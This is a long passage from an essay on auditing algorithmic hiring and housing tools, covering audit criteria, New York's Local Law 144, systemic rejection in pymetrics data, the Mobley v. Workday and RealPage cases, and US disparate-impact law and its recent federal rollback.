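Auditors who test only for failures, however many, take the tool's purpose for granted. In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) designed a grid that auditors can use to identify the assumptions used to justify hiring tools, such as the idea that a face on camera reveals a person's character.

*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) extends this concern to every AI system that makes important decisions. Its main example is software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's cost competently, so a test of its accuracy would have shown little wrong. But hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need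 would have raised the Black share of patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In the "power test", the auditor asks four questions: who defined the problem and what alternatives they considered, who controls the data and the model, who gets the benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision.

These questions are easy to apply to tenant screening. If an auditor asked who defined the problem, the vendor would have to explain why its score predicts eviction filings rather than unpaid rent. Asking who bears the errors would show that a landlord saves an hour of checking while a renter spends weeks correcting a record. To find out who can contest a decision, the auditor could dispute a false record and see whether anyone with the power to correct it replies.

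Ragnedda and Ruiu expect critics to object that auditors should assess systems and leave policy to others. They agree that auditors should not replace lawmakers or courts. But they argue that a vendor has already made a policy choice when it decides what to predict, and that treating this choice as a technical detail only protects it from criticism. This is a good reason to make auditors report the choice, but it doesn't settle what they should do if they think the choice was bad.

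### Whether a company can fail

Some professional auditors think an open-ended list cannot support an audit. Lam and colleagues distinguish an audit from a risk assessment, which may produce a ranked list of concerns. In their view, an audit needs published criteria clear enough for an auditor to determine from the evidence whether a company has met each one. Without shared criteria, two auditors could examine the same tool and reach different conclusions, and an auditor who wrongly reassured the public could face legal claims.

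The HireVue audit supports their objection. ORCAA wrote that its "areas of concern" did not mean HireVue had failed to meet any agreed standard, and that much work on fairness is continual improvement rather than a checklist. An applicant who read the report would learn a lot about what worried people, but not what would have counted as failing.

The best reply comes from Lam and colleagues' own practice. When they wrote criteria for Local Law 144, they decided that calculating impact ratios was not enough. Their criteria also require a company to name someone responsible for the risk of bias, show that this person has done the job, and produce a risk assessment that identifies and evaluates the relevant risks. A company therefore fails if it has never considered how its tool might harm people.

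Lam and colleagues also explain how a risk assessment can improve the calculation. Suppose a company discovers that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results. An auditor who knows this can check who appears on the first page, instead of counting everyone on the list as selected.

So an audit can cover a long list of harms and still reach a clear verdict, provided that someone turns the concerns into criteria before it begins. These criteria can be ratios and redlines for harms that auditors know how to measure. For the rest, an auditor can at least check whether the company looked for them, but the company may look in the wrong places. Lam and colleagues' main criteria for the risk assessment do not mention asking applicants, and their auditors work largely from documents that the company supplies, so a vendor could pass with a careful assessment written entirely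 by its own staff.

### Letting the public rank the harms

If vendors shouldn't choose the list alone, one alternative is to ask many ordinary people. Alexander, Li and colleagues tried this in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, published in November 2026. They studied everyday decisions by AI agents rather than hiring or housing tools, but their results are some of the best evidence on how the public judges which biases matter.

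The researchers first had GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, gender identities and political views, with 20 characters in each group. The characters chose between two reasonable actions in situations such as ordering lunch or looking after a feverish child. The researchers kept the situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly, and ended up with 506 cases of bias. Since they had searched for differences and discarded most situations that showed none, this number doesn't indicate how common such bias is.

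They then showed 500 American adults pairs drawn from 306 of the 506 cases and asked which case in each pair should get priority for review. The participants made 8,010 choices. The highest-ranked case involved socialising before a job interview, and the lowest-ranked involved reading to a child at bedtime.

Unlike an auditor who follows the four-fifths rule, the participants mostly did not give priority to the largest gaps. The size of the gap had almost no correlation with a case's priority for race (0.04) or gender identity (0.06), and a modest one for political views (0.26). Participants gave higher priority to decisions with serious consequences, and to cases in which every character in a group made the same choice, which looked to them like stereotyping. In their written explanations, they also mentioned how many people a situation affects. One participant put a case about meals ahead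 of one about childcare because "not everyone has children, everyone eats".

It makes sense to consider the consequences of harms, which an auditor who looks only at ratios will neglect. Judging harms by how many people they affect is riskier. Few applicants are deaf, so a crowd that favours widely shared problems could put an inaccessible interview near the bottom of the list, even though it shuts deaf applicants out completely.

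The participants also overlooked stereotypes they found believable. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant complained that the AI had made women seem scared, while another thought the choice fitted how women behave. Of the 451 explanations analysed, 13 defended a difference by appealing to a stereotype, and another nine rejected a difference because it contradicted one. Though few, these cases show how reviewers can miss a familiar prejudice. Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority overall, although the AI repeatedly portrayed non-binary people as unusually private.

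Participants who judged the same pair of cases chose the same one only 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. Their combined choices still clearly separated 70 cases from the rest, compared with an average of 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random. An auditor could therefore learn something by asking 500 people, but very little by asking five.

Alexander and colleagues recommend using such rankings to guide further investigation, recording dissenting views, and deliberately including the communities that the cases describe. The crowd also had no say in which traits to test. The researchers had chosen race, gender identity and political views to match earlier work, so no participant could prioritize a case about age or disability.

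### What New York left off its list

Age and disability are also missing from Local Law 144, because the EEO-1 categories it relies on cover only race, ethnicity and sex. Cen and Alur point out that auditors may examine other matters but don't have to. They also note that auditors aren't allowed to infer an applicant's race or sex, so anyone who leaves those questions blank is left out of the analysis, even if the tool has inferred the answers.

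Leaving out age matters because software can discriminate by age and still produce good ratios for sex. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a case with the EEOC, which had accused it of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to such a company, including 200 women over 55 and 150 men over 60. The software rejects all 350 and passes half of the remaining women and half of the remaining men, so 40% of all the women and 42.5% of all the men pass, an impact ratio of 0.94. The company could publish that figure under Local Law 144 without revealing that the software rejected everyone in the older groups.

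Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working under the law and concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The ACLU of Florida wants audits to report results by age and disability as well as by race and sex, and for combinations of these traits.

Adding age would be fairly simple. HireVue tested its scores for differences by age before its 2020 audit, three years before New York began enforcing its law. Disability is harder, because employers often don't ask about it and applicants may not want to disclose it. The term also covers people with very different needs. If six of an employer's 2,000 applicants are deaf, an impact ratio for them would mean almost nothing, but a single ratio for all disabled applicants could hide the fact that none of the six finished the interview.

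To cover disability, lawmakers would therefore have to add a different kind of test as well as another row in the table. They could require auditors to ask disabled people which parts of an application cause problems, and then have disabled testers attempt the whole process. An auditor wouldn't need statistics to identify a barrier if a deaf tester couldn't get past the first question.

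## Testing for harm across many employers and landlords

Suppose the mechanic applies to ten garages and all ten reject her. An auditor at any one of them would find a single rejection among hundreds and couldn't tell from that garage's records that the other nine had rejected her too. If all ten bought their screening software from the same vendor, she may have had one chance rather than ten. Some researchers think auditors should examine a whole market, because an audit of one tool at one company can't detect this harm.

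Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Systemic rejection occurs when an applicant is rejected from every position they applied for. Monoculture doesn't guarantee systemic rejection, since ten employers could share a vendor whose models each favour different people. Systemic rejection can also happen without software, if ten garage owners all dislike the same applicant.

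*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a study by researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities, reports that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used the vendor HireVue in May 2023. To find out how such market concentration affects applicants, the researchers obtained four years of records from another vendor, pymetrics.

### The cost of being rejected everywhere

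Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer's software rejects 400 of them. If the 4,000 rejections are spread evenly, each person is rejected four times and passes six times. If the ten employers use identical software, the same 400 people are rejected by all ten and the other 600 by none. Each employer passes 60% of applicants in both cases, so its own records look the same.

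The 400 are much worse off in the second case because all ten employers reject them. Someone rejected by only four still has six who might hire them. The researchers cite evidence that long unemployment uses up people's savings, damages their health and drives some of them to stop looking for work. It also makes employers less likely to interview them, which can lead to more rejections.

Separate decisions also limit the damage from mistakes. If ten recruiters judge the mechanic independently, one may notice a strength the others missed. But when a single model rates her too low, every employer that uses it repeats the mistake, and the economy may lose a good mechanic.

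### Four million applications to one vendor

The pymetrics records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as trust, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from the results of random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1.

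The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as pymetrics does in its published research. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers treated these as rejections, because the average position received 2,404 applications and recruiters could hardly read them all.

They first looked for adverse impact by race. The table compares the pooled results with those for individual positions, leaving out positions where too few applicants reported their race.

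| Group | Pooled pass rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

Every pooled ratio is well above 0.8, so an auditor who treated the vendor as a single employer would find nothing to report. As in the earlier two-job example, pooling hid the gaps in individual positions.

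The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact only if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some significant gaps by chance, so they also applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without it, they would have counted 136 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants instead of 82.

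These positions were popular, so they received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications even though they were only about a tenth of all positions. Almost 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models for the affected positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

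Adverse impact on Black applicants varied by occupation, appearing in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but 3.1% of sales positions. Adverse impact by sex was rare, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one. But about half of Black women applied to at least one position with adverse impact on Black women, which an auditor testing only by sex would have missed.

pymetrics had tried to prevent this. The outside researchers who audited the company in 2020 confirmed that it had constrained the seven models they inspected to avoid adverse impact during training. They could not see how the models would treat the people who later applied, and a model that treats groups similarly in its training data may not do so among real applicants.

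### How many people failed every time

Some applicants will fail everywhere by bad luck, so the researchers needed to know how many to expect. They compared the observed rate of systemic rejection with a baseline that assumes each position's decision is independent of the others. For an applicant who applies to $k$ positions with selection rates $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_k$, the baseline chance of failing them all is:

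$$\text{baseline} = (1-s_1)\times(1-s_2)\times\dots\times(1-s_k)$$

The researchers averaged this baseline over all applicants who had applied to the same number of positions. For example, if three employers pass 50%, 60% and 70% of applicants, the baseline is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. If 15% of people who apply to all three fail everywhere, the employers are rejecting the same people more often than they would if they decided independently.

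In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were rejected from all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten were rejected from all ten. If every position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people would have been rejected from all four and about one in 6,000 from all ten. The researchers calculated a more exact baseline using each position's actual selection rate, and the observed rate was significantly higher than this baseline for every number of applications they examined.

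The 4% figure for ten applications represents only about 21 people, since just 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions. The figure for four applications is more reliable because 35,712 people applied to four positions, and roughly 3,600 of them failed every time.

The researchers found 42 models that were each used by more than one company. An applicant to two companies that shared a model got the same score from both, but few people applied to two such companies, so shared models explain little of the pattern.

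More often, different models scored the same evidence. pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so playing badly once could hurt an applicant's chances with every pymetrics client they applied to in that period. If the models gave similar weight to the same games, they would tend to reject the same people.

### Comparing the software with other employers

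The researchers then checked whether employers without a common vendor also reject the same people. They used data from an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent fictitious applications to large US companies. No fictitious person had applied everywhere with an identical résumé, so the researchers treated résumés as one applicant if they shared a name and other key details, such as age group and club memberships.

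| Applications per person | People | Expected to fail every time | Actually failed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Here the baseline predicted the results well, with no statistically significant difference between the expected and actual rates. The researchers conclude that the extra systemic rejection in the pymetrics data may be a feature of screening by one vendor rather than of hiring in general.

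This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, so there were no consistently weak applicants for employers to agree about. Real applicants differ, and if some of the people who played pymetrics' games were poorly suited to all the jobs they wanted, ten careful recruiters working separately might also have all rejected them. The researchers who studied pymetrics had no independent measure of applicants' ability and acknowledge that this limits their finding about systemic rejection. It doesn't affect their finding of adverse impact, which doesn't require such a measure.

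A fairer comparison would follow real people who applied both to employers that share a vendor and to employers that don't. If they did much better with the second group, after the auditor accounted for how selective each job was, differences in ability would be less likely to explain the gap.

### Whether applying more widely helps

People might fail everywhere they apply because they apply for the wrong jobs. The researchers could test this because a pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results. They chose 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run the applicants' stored results through its other models, as if they had applied everywhere. This produced usable results for 939 people and 495 models.

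Everyone in the sample passed at least 52 of the pymetrics models, or about 11%. The models would therefore have recommended each person for some positions, so pymetrics had no universal blacklist.

But nobody applies for 495 jobs, many of them in other countries or professions. The researchers therefore limited each person to the models that had screened them and any others that had screened some of the same applicants as those models. This left an average of 145 models per person. They then drew models at random from each person's set and counted how many draws it took before almost everyone had passed at least one.

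The rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1% only after 25 applications, compared with 10 if the models had made independent decisions. The exact number is uncertain, since 0.1% of 939 people is about one person. But about 84% of applicants in the full data applied to only one position with pymetrics' clients, and only 19 people applied to 20 or more. Even applicants who passed gained only a chance that a recruiter would consider them.

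### What one vendor's data can't settle

The study covers only one vendor, pymetrics, which scored applicants on games rather than résumés. Résumé-screening tools may agree with each other more or less often. Some of the 4% whom pymetrics rejected every time may have found work with employers that used another vendor or none.

About 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers think they undercounted adverse impact as a result, partly because they had to exclude positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. But applicants who reported their race may differ from those who didn't, so the true gap for a particular position could be larger or smaller than the recorded one. The four-fifths rule and the racial categories are also American, but the applicants came from many countries, and London was the most common city.

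The records also do not show whom employers finally hired or whether the games predicted good work. The researchers could not test whether an equally good model would have had less adverse impact. Their results therefore justify further investigation of these positions but do not prove that any employer broke the law.

### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, whose recruiting software serves many employers, in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and that every one rejected him, some within hours (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Mobley and the other plaintiffs allege that the tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people. They also allege that Workday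 trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce old biases.

Workday denies all this. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare applicants' qualifications with those the employer wants, and that they are "not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". It also argues that its customers decide whom to reject.

No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern who can sue, on what claims, and whether they can sue together. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the disparate-impact claim to continue. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of the employers, because the employers had plausibly given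 it their traditional job of advancing and rejecting candidates. A vendor in this position can face a discrimination claim even though it isn't the one hiring.

In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Workday had objected that employers use its software differently and that applicants have different qualifications, but the court's order explains that the central question, whether the recommendation system disadvantages people over 40, is the same for everyone in the group. The decision was preliminary and concerned allegations, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard Mobley had to meet as a "low bar".

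Two rulings in 2026 settled further preliminary disputes. In March, the judge rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In June, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the judge allowed claims under California law and a claim that software can infer illness from clues such as employment gaps. The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

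On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify the case as a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Workday and the plaintiffs disagree about whether Workday's customers are using one system. Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. If so, an auditor can't assume that employers use the same system just because they share a vendor. Employers with different vendors may also be using the same tool. For example, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's software incorporates pymetrics, while Workday says the feature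 in question only connects employers to other companies' AI.

An auditor would need the selection rate for each job Mobley applied for before treating his 100 rejections as evidence. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, only about one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected from all of them. But if the jobs Mobley applied for made offers to 2% of applicants, the share would be about 13%.

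Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is the right comparison, but the plaintiffs' own accounts are poor evidence for either side, because people join such a lawsuit after many rejections. An auditor would need to compare the two groups of employers using a random sample of Workday applicants. The records the plaintiffs have obtained wouldn't allow this comparison for age, which their expert did not analyse because, according to Workday, the data doesn't include it.

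### When landlords share rent-setting software

A market-wide harm can occur without discrimination or rejection. RealPage, for example, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. If the software raises rents for everyone, an auditor who compares groups or changes the names on applications will find no difference, because every renter pays too much.

Suppose a landlord rents out 100 flats at $1,500 a month, earning $150,000. If the landlord raised the rent to $1,600 and ten tenants moved to a cheaper building next door, the remaining 90 would pay only $144,000. But if the neighbouring landlord raised rents too, perhaps only three tenants would leave, and the other 97 would pay $155,200. Landlords who all follow the same software could therefore profit from increases that none of them could sustain alone. Anyone checking a single landlord's records would see only a profitable rent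 increase.

Renters made this kind of accusation in a series of lawsuits in late 2022 and early 2023. They sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that RealPage's software let landlords collude to raise rents (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They relied on antitrust law, which protects competition, rather than on the Fair Housing Act.

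A federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to a filing of 15 October 2026. The court has not decided whether anyone fixed prices, and the settling companies deny wrongdoing, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website. The companies have also agreed to change their business practices. The settlements cover people who rented from landlords with a licence for the software between October 2018 and November 2025.

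Some government cases continue. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that the attorneys general of Washington, D.C. and four states can still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not compensation for residents covered by the private settlements. In a separate case, a group of states argues that RealPage's settlement with the federal government doesn't end their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

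An auditor could look for this harm by comparing rents and empty flats before and after landlords adopt the software, using similar buildings without it as a control. GAO reported higher rents and lower occupancy among users of such software, which is consistent with collusion, but a landlord who had been charging too little might see the same results without colluding. The comparison can also underestimate the harm, because landlords without the software may raise their rents when their neighbours do. The auditor should therefore also find out whether the software uses competitors' private data and how often landlords accept its recommendations.

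Employers could weaken competition in a similar way. The pymetrics researchers note that employers are not allowed to collude to set wages, and they warn that rivals who share a hiring vendor, and possibly pool their data, may compete less for workers.

### Who could run a market-wide audit

An auditor hired by one employer can't test for harm across many employers, because that employer sees only its own applicants. Outsiders can send fictitious applications to many employers, as Kline and colleagues did. But they can't see which software scored each application, and they would struggle to fake convincing results on game-based assessments.

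Vendors have the best records. An audit for systemic rejection needs each application's position, date, model, score and pass mark, plus an applicant number that stays the same across employers. To test for adverse impact, the auditor also needs applicants' protected traits. If employers can switch the tool off, as Workday says its customers can, the records must show which employers had it on. The employer's final decision would show whether applicants the software rejected got an interview anyway.

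An auditor with access to the models could repeat the simulation and see how people would have fared with other employers or landlords. With language models, the auditor would have to score each application several times to separate real disagreement between models from random variation in each model's scores.

A vendor could run such an audit itself, but it has little reason to publish unfavorable results. pymetrics' own researchers had reported only pooled results, which showed no adverse impact. One proposal in the newer study is for government agencies to use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records. The EEO-1 reports that agencies already collect are no substitute, because they count a company's employees and don't track one person's applications to several companies. Where privacy rules prevent agencies from linking applications, the study's alternative is to monitor unemployment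 and the length of job searches through household surveys. That would be a much less precise test, since people also search for longer when the economy is weak.

An agency that found systemic rejection might still be unable to act on it, because the people a vendor rejects everywhere may share a way of playing its screening game but no protected trait.

An auditor also can't tell from one vendor's records whether other vendors' tools reject the same people. Tools from different companies may do so if they share training data or an underlying model, while several models from one company may produce different decisions about the same person. Market share is therefore a poor measure of the harm. To study a whole job market, an auditor would need to match applicants across vendors, which would create a sensitive record of everyone's job search.

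Independent researchers can do part of this work when a vendor cooperates. pymetrics had 30 days to review the study before publication and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not stop them from publishing their findings. The researchers also had to agree not to share the data and to delete it when their access ended, so other researchers can't easily check the results.

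Few vendors have offered even this much access. The researchers want legislators to consider requiring it, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for online platforms with at least 45 million users there. They worry that without a requirement, their results could discourage vendors from sharing data or asking applicants about race.

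## Is an unequal outcome a harm when the treatment was equal?

The pymetrics models scored everyone's games the same way, yet some of the models had an adverse impact on Black applicants. People who think discrimination means unequal treatment see nothing wrong with such a model, while people who think it includes unjustified unequal outcomes would want an explanation for the disparity. Testing for both unequal treatment and unequal outcomes doesn't resolve the disagreement, because a tool can pass one test and fail the other.

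### Two tools with opposite results

Suppose a delivery company's software rejects everyone who lives more than 10 km from the depot. Two groups of 200 people apply, and the software rejects fewer people from group A because more of them live nearby. A second company's software marks down names that are common in group B, but its group B applicants are better qualified, so the two groups pass equally often.

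| | Distance rule | Name penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Group A passed | 120 of 200 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Group B passed | 84 of 200 (42%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Impact ratio for B | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Extra group B passes if only the names change | 0 | 24 |

The distance rule fails the four-fifths rule, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance ($z = 3.6$). But a correspondence test finds no difference in treatment, because the software doesn't use names.

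The second company selects both groups at equal rates, although it rejected 24 people in group B because of their names. It doesn't help them that 100 other people in group B passed. If the company removed the penalty and kept the same pass mark, group B would pass at 62% and group A's impact ratio would fall to 0.81, so treating everyone alike would make the company's published ratios look worse.

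The name penalty is disparate treatment, and both sides condemn it. They disagree about the distance rule.

### Equal treatment and the fear of quotas

Defenders of the distance rule can point out that the company asked every applicant the same question. Title VII forbids discrimination against "any individual" because of race or sex, and two people who live 12 km away get the same answer whichever group they belong to. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the law therefore guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes. The company also didn't decide where the two groups live. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* quotes Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote that a racial imbalance can result from "any number of innocent private decisions".

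Critics of disparate impact also say that it has no natural limit. The FTC cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could find a job qualification from a real case that had no disparate impact on any group. She had not had to pay. If every qualification affects some group more than another, officials can accuse almost any employer they choose.

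Their most serious worry is that employers will protect themselves by using quotas. The delivery company could raise its impact ratio in minutes by accepting people from group B who live up to 15 km away. It would then treat two neighbours differently because they belong to different groups.

The Office of Legal Counsel gives the example of New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others in a promotion exam. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that throwing out the results was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

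These are good reasons not to treat a gap as proof of discrimination, but weaker reasons not to look for gaps, since an employer can investigate one without imposing a quota. The Office of Legal Counsel also argues mainly from legal cases and employers' incentives, not from evidence of how often employers adopt quotas.

### Unjustified barriers and hidden proxies

Defenders of disparate impact usually start with Griggs v. Duke Power. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, although neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often than white ones. The Supreme Court said Title VII was meant to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". A person rejected because of a pointless requirement has missed out on a job, even if the employer applied the requirement to everyone.

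The case also shows how hard it is to prove intent. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect, yet the lower courts found that it had not intended to discriminate. Proving intent may be impossible when a model has learned a proxy that nobody at the company chose or noticed.

The Office of Legal Counsel reads Griggs differently. It argues that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, and that courts should use disparate impact only to expose practices likely to conceal such intent. This approach could catch a manager who chooses a test to keep people out, but it would probably miss a model that excludes the same people by accident, even though they lose just as much.

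Whether the distance rule harms anyone unfairly depends on whether distance matters for the job. If drivers who live far away leave the company much sooner, it has a reason for the rule, though there may be a better one. If they don't, the rule has needlessly rejected 196 people. Of these, 116 are in group B and 80 are in group A, so equal treatment hasn't protected group A either.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

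US law tries to separate justified gaps in outcomes from unjustified ones. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a claim that reaches trial has three steps.

The applicant must first show that a particular practice caused the gap. In Wards Cove v. Atonio (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were not white, while most other employees were white. The Supreme Court ruled that this comparison wasn't enough, because the workers had to identify the practice responsible.

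That is easy for the distance rule but much harder for a score that combines hundreds of features. Title VII lets an applicant challenge a whole decision-making process if its parts can't be separated for analysis. An auditor with access to the model may be able to separate them by removing one feature at a time and recalculating the impact ratio.

The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". Title VII defines neither phrase, and the two sides disagree about how much evidence an employer needs. The 1978 Guidelines call for a detailed validation study. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential documentation requirements for a study that compares scores with job performance. It considers this burden unlawful and says employers need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

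The delivery company could meet the looser standard by explaining that people with short journeys are more likely to arrive on time, but the Guidelines would require evidence that they are. The looser standard would be harder to apply to the personality tools whose scores changed with a résumé's file format. An employer may have a sensible reason to ask about personality, but a score is arbitrary if it depends on whether the applicant sends a PDF.

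Even if the employer justifies the practice, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel would require the alternative to work "just as well" and cost no more. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that white people and men can bring these claims too. Men could therefore bring a claim against an employer if its software passed them at a much lower rate than women without a good reason.

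### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Software makes alternatives easier to find. A vendor can train many models on the same records, and several may predict the outcome about equally well while passing different applicants. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. An auditor with access to the records and the training procedure can look for a model that is as accurate as the current one but has a smaller gap in pass rates between groups.

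Suppose the delivery company wants drivers who will stay for at least a year. The auditor tests three models on the records of 1,000 drivers the company hired before it introduced the distance rule. Later records would not be useful because they include nobody who lived more than 10 km away.

| What the model uses | Correct predictions | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the driver lives within 10 km | 70% | 0.70 |
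| Travel time to the depot | 71% | 0.88 |
| No information about location | 66% | 0.95 |

Travel time looks like a better choice than distance. Perhaps many people in group B live 12 km away on a fast bus route, while some in group A live 8 km away with no bus. The third model has the smallest gap, but it is 4 percentage points less accurate than the distance rule, so an employer could argue that it isn't equally effective.

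With only 1,000 records, a difference of one or two percentage points in accuracy may be due to chance. If the law required an applicant to prove that an alternative model was exactly as accurate, an employer with few records could reject almost any alternative. The auditor should therefore decide, before comparing the models, how large a loss of accuracy would matter.

A model can also have a high impact ratio by luck. If a vendor tries 500 models and picks the one with the highest ratio, that model probably just happened to suit the test records. The auditor should test it again on people whose records were not used in the search. For example, the limits that pymetrics set during training did not prevent adverse impact among real applicants.

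The search can also include models that predict something different. The hospital software would have selected different patients if it had predicted need instead of cost. A pymetrics model might pass different applicants if it predicted good work instead of resemblance to current employees.

Searching for alternatives also carries a legal risk. The Office of Legal Counsel says that even a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. But it also treats an employer's refusal to adopt an equally good alternative as evidence of discrimination. If the delivery company switched to travel time to pass more people from group B, it would be unclear which principle applied.

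In Ricci, the Supreme Court said that employers may consider, before they use a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. The delivery company would therefore face less legal risk if it compared models before scoring any applicants, and then applied the same model and pass mark to everyone.

### The federal retreat

The US government has been abandoning disparate impact since 23 April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It required agencies to give such cases low priority and review their regulations.

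On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department issued a final rule removing disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The rule doesn't change Title VII, the law under which most job applicants would sue.

In January 2026, HUD proposed to delete its disparate-impact rule for housing and leave the matter to the courts (HUD, 2026). HUD had adopted the rule in 2013 and amended it in 2020, but a court blocked the 2020 version before it took effect, and HUD restored the original in 2023. HUD argues that the rule is unnecessary because courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of a law after a 2024 Supreme Court decision. It also says that deleting the rule would not affect anyone's rights.

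HUD does not appear to have finalised its proposal by early December 2026. In August it proposed a further change to its rules for organisations it funds and reopened public comments for 60 days.

Other agencies have gone further. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule in April 2026 ending disparate-impact liability under its regulation on credit discrimination, according to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department abandoned the disparate-impact standard for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

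The FTC followed on 7 August (the date given in Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*), saying it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context. It also listed the four-fifths rule among the "suspect methodologies" for measuring gaps, and criticised investigators who guess people's race from their surnames and addresses. The second criticism is partly valid for auditors, since wrong guesses can hide a real gap.

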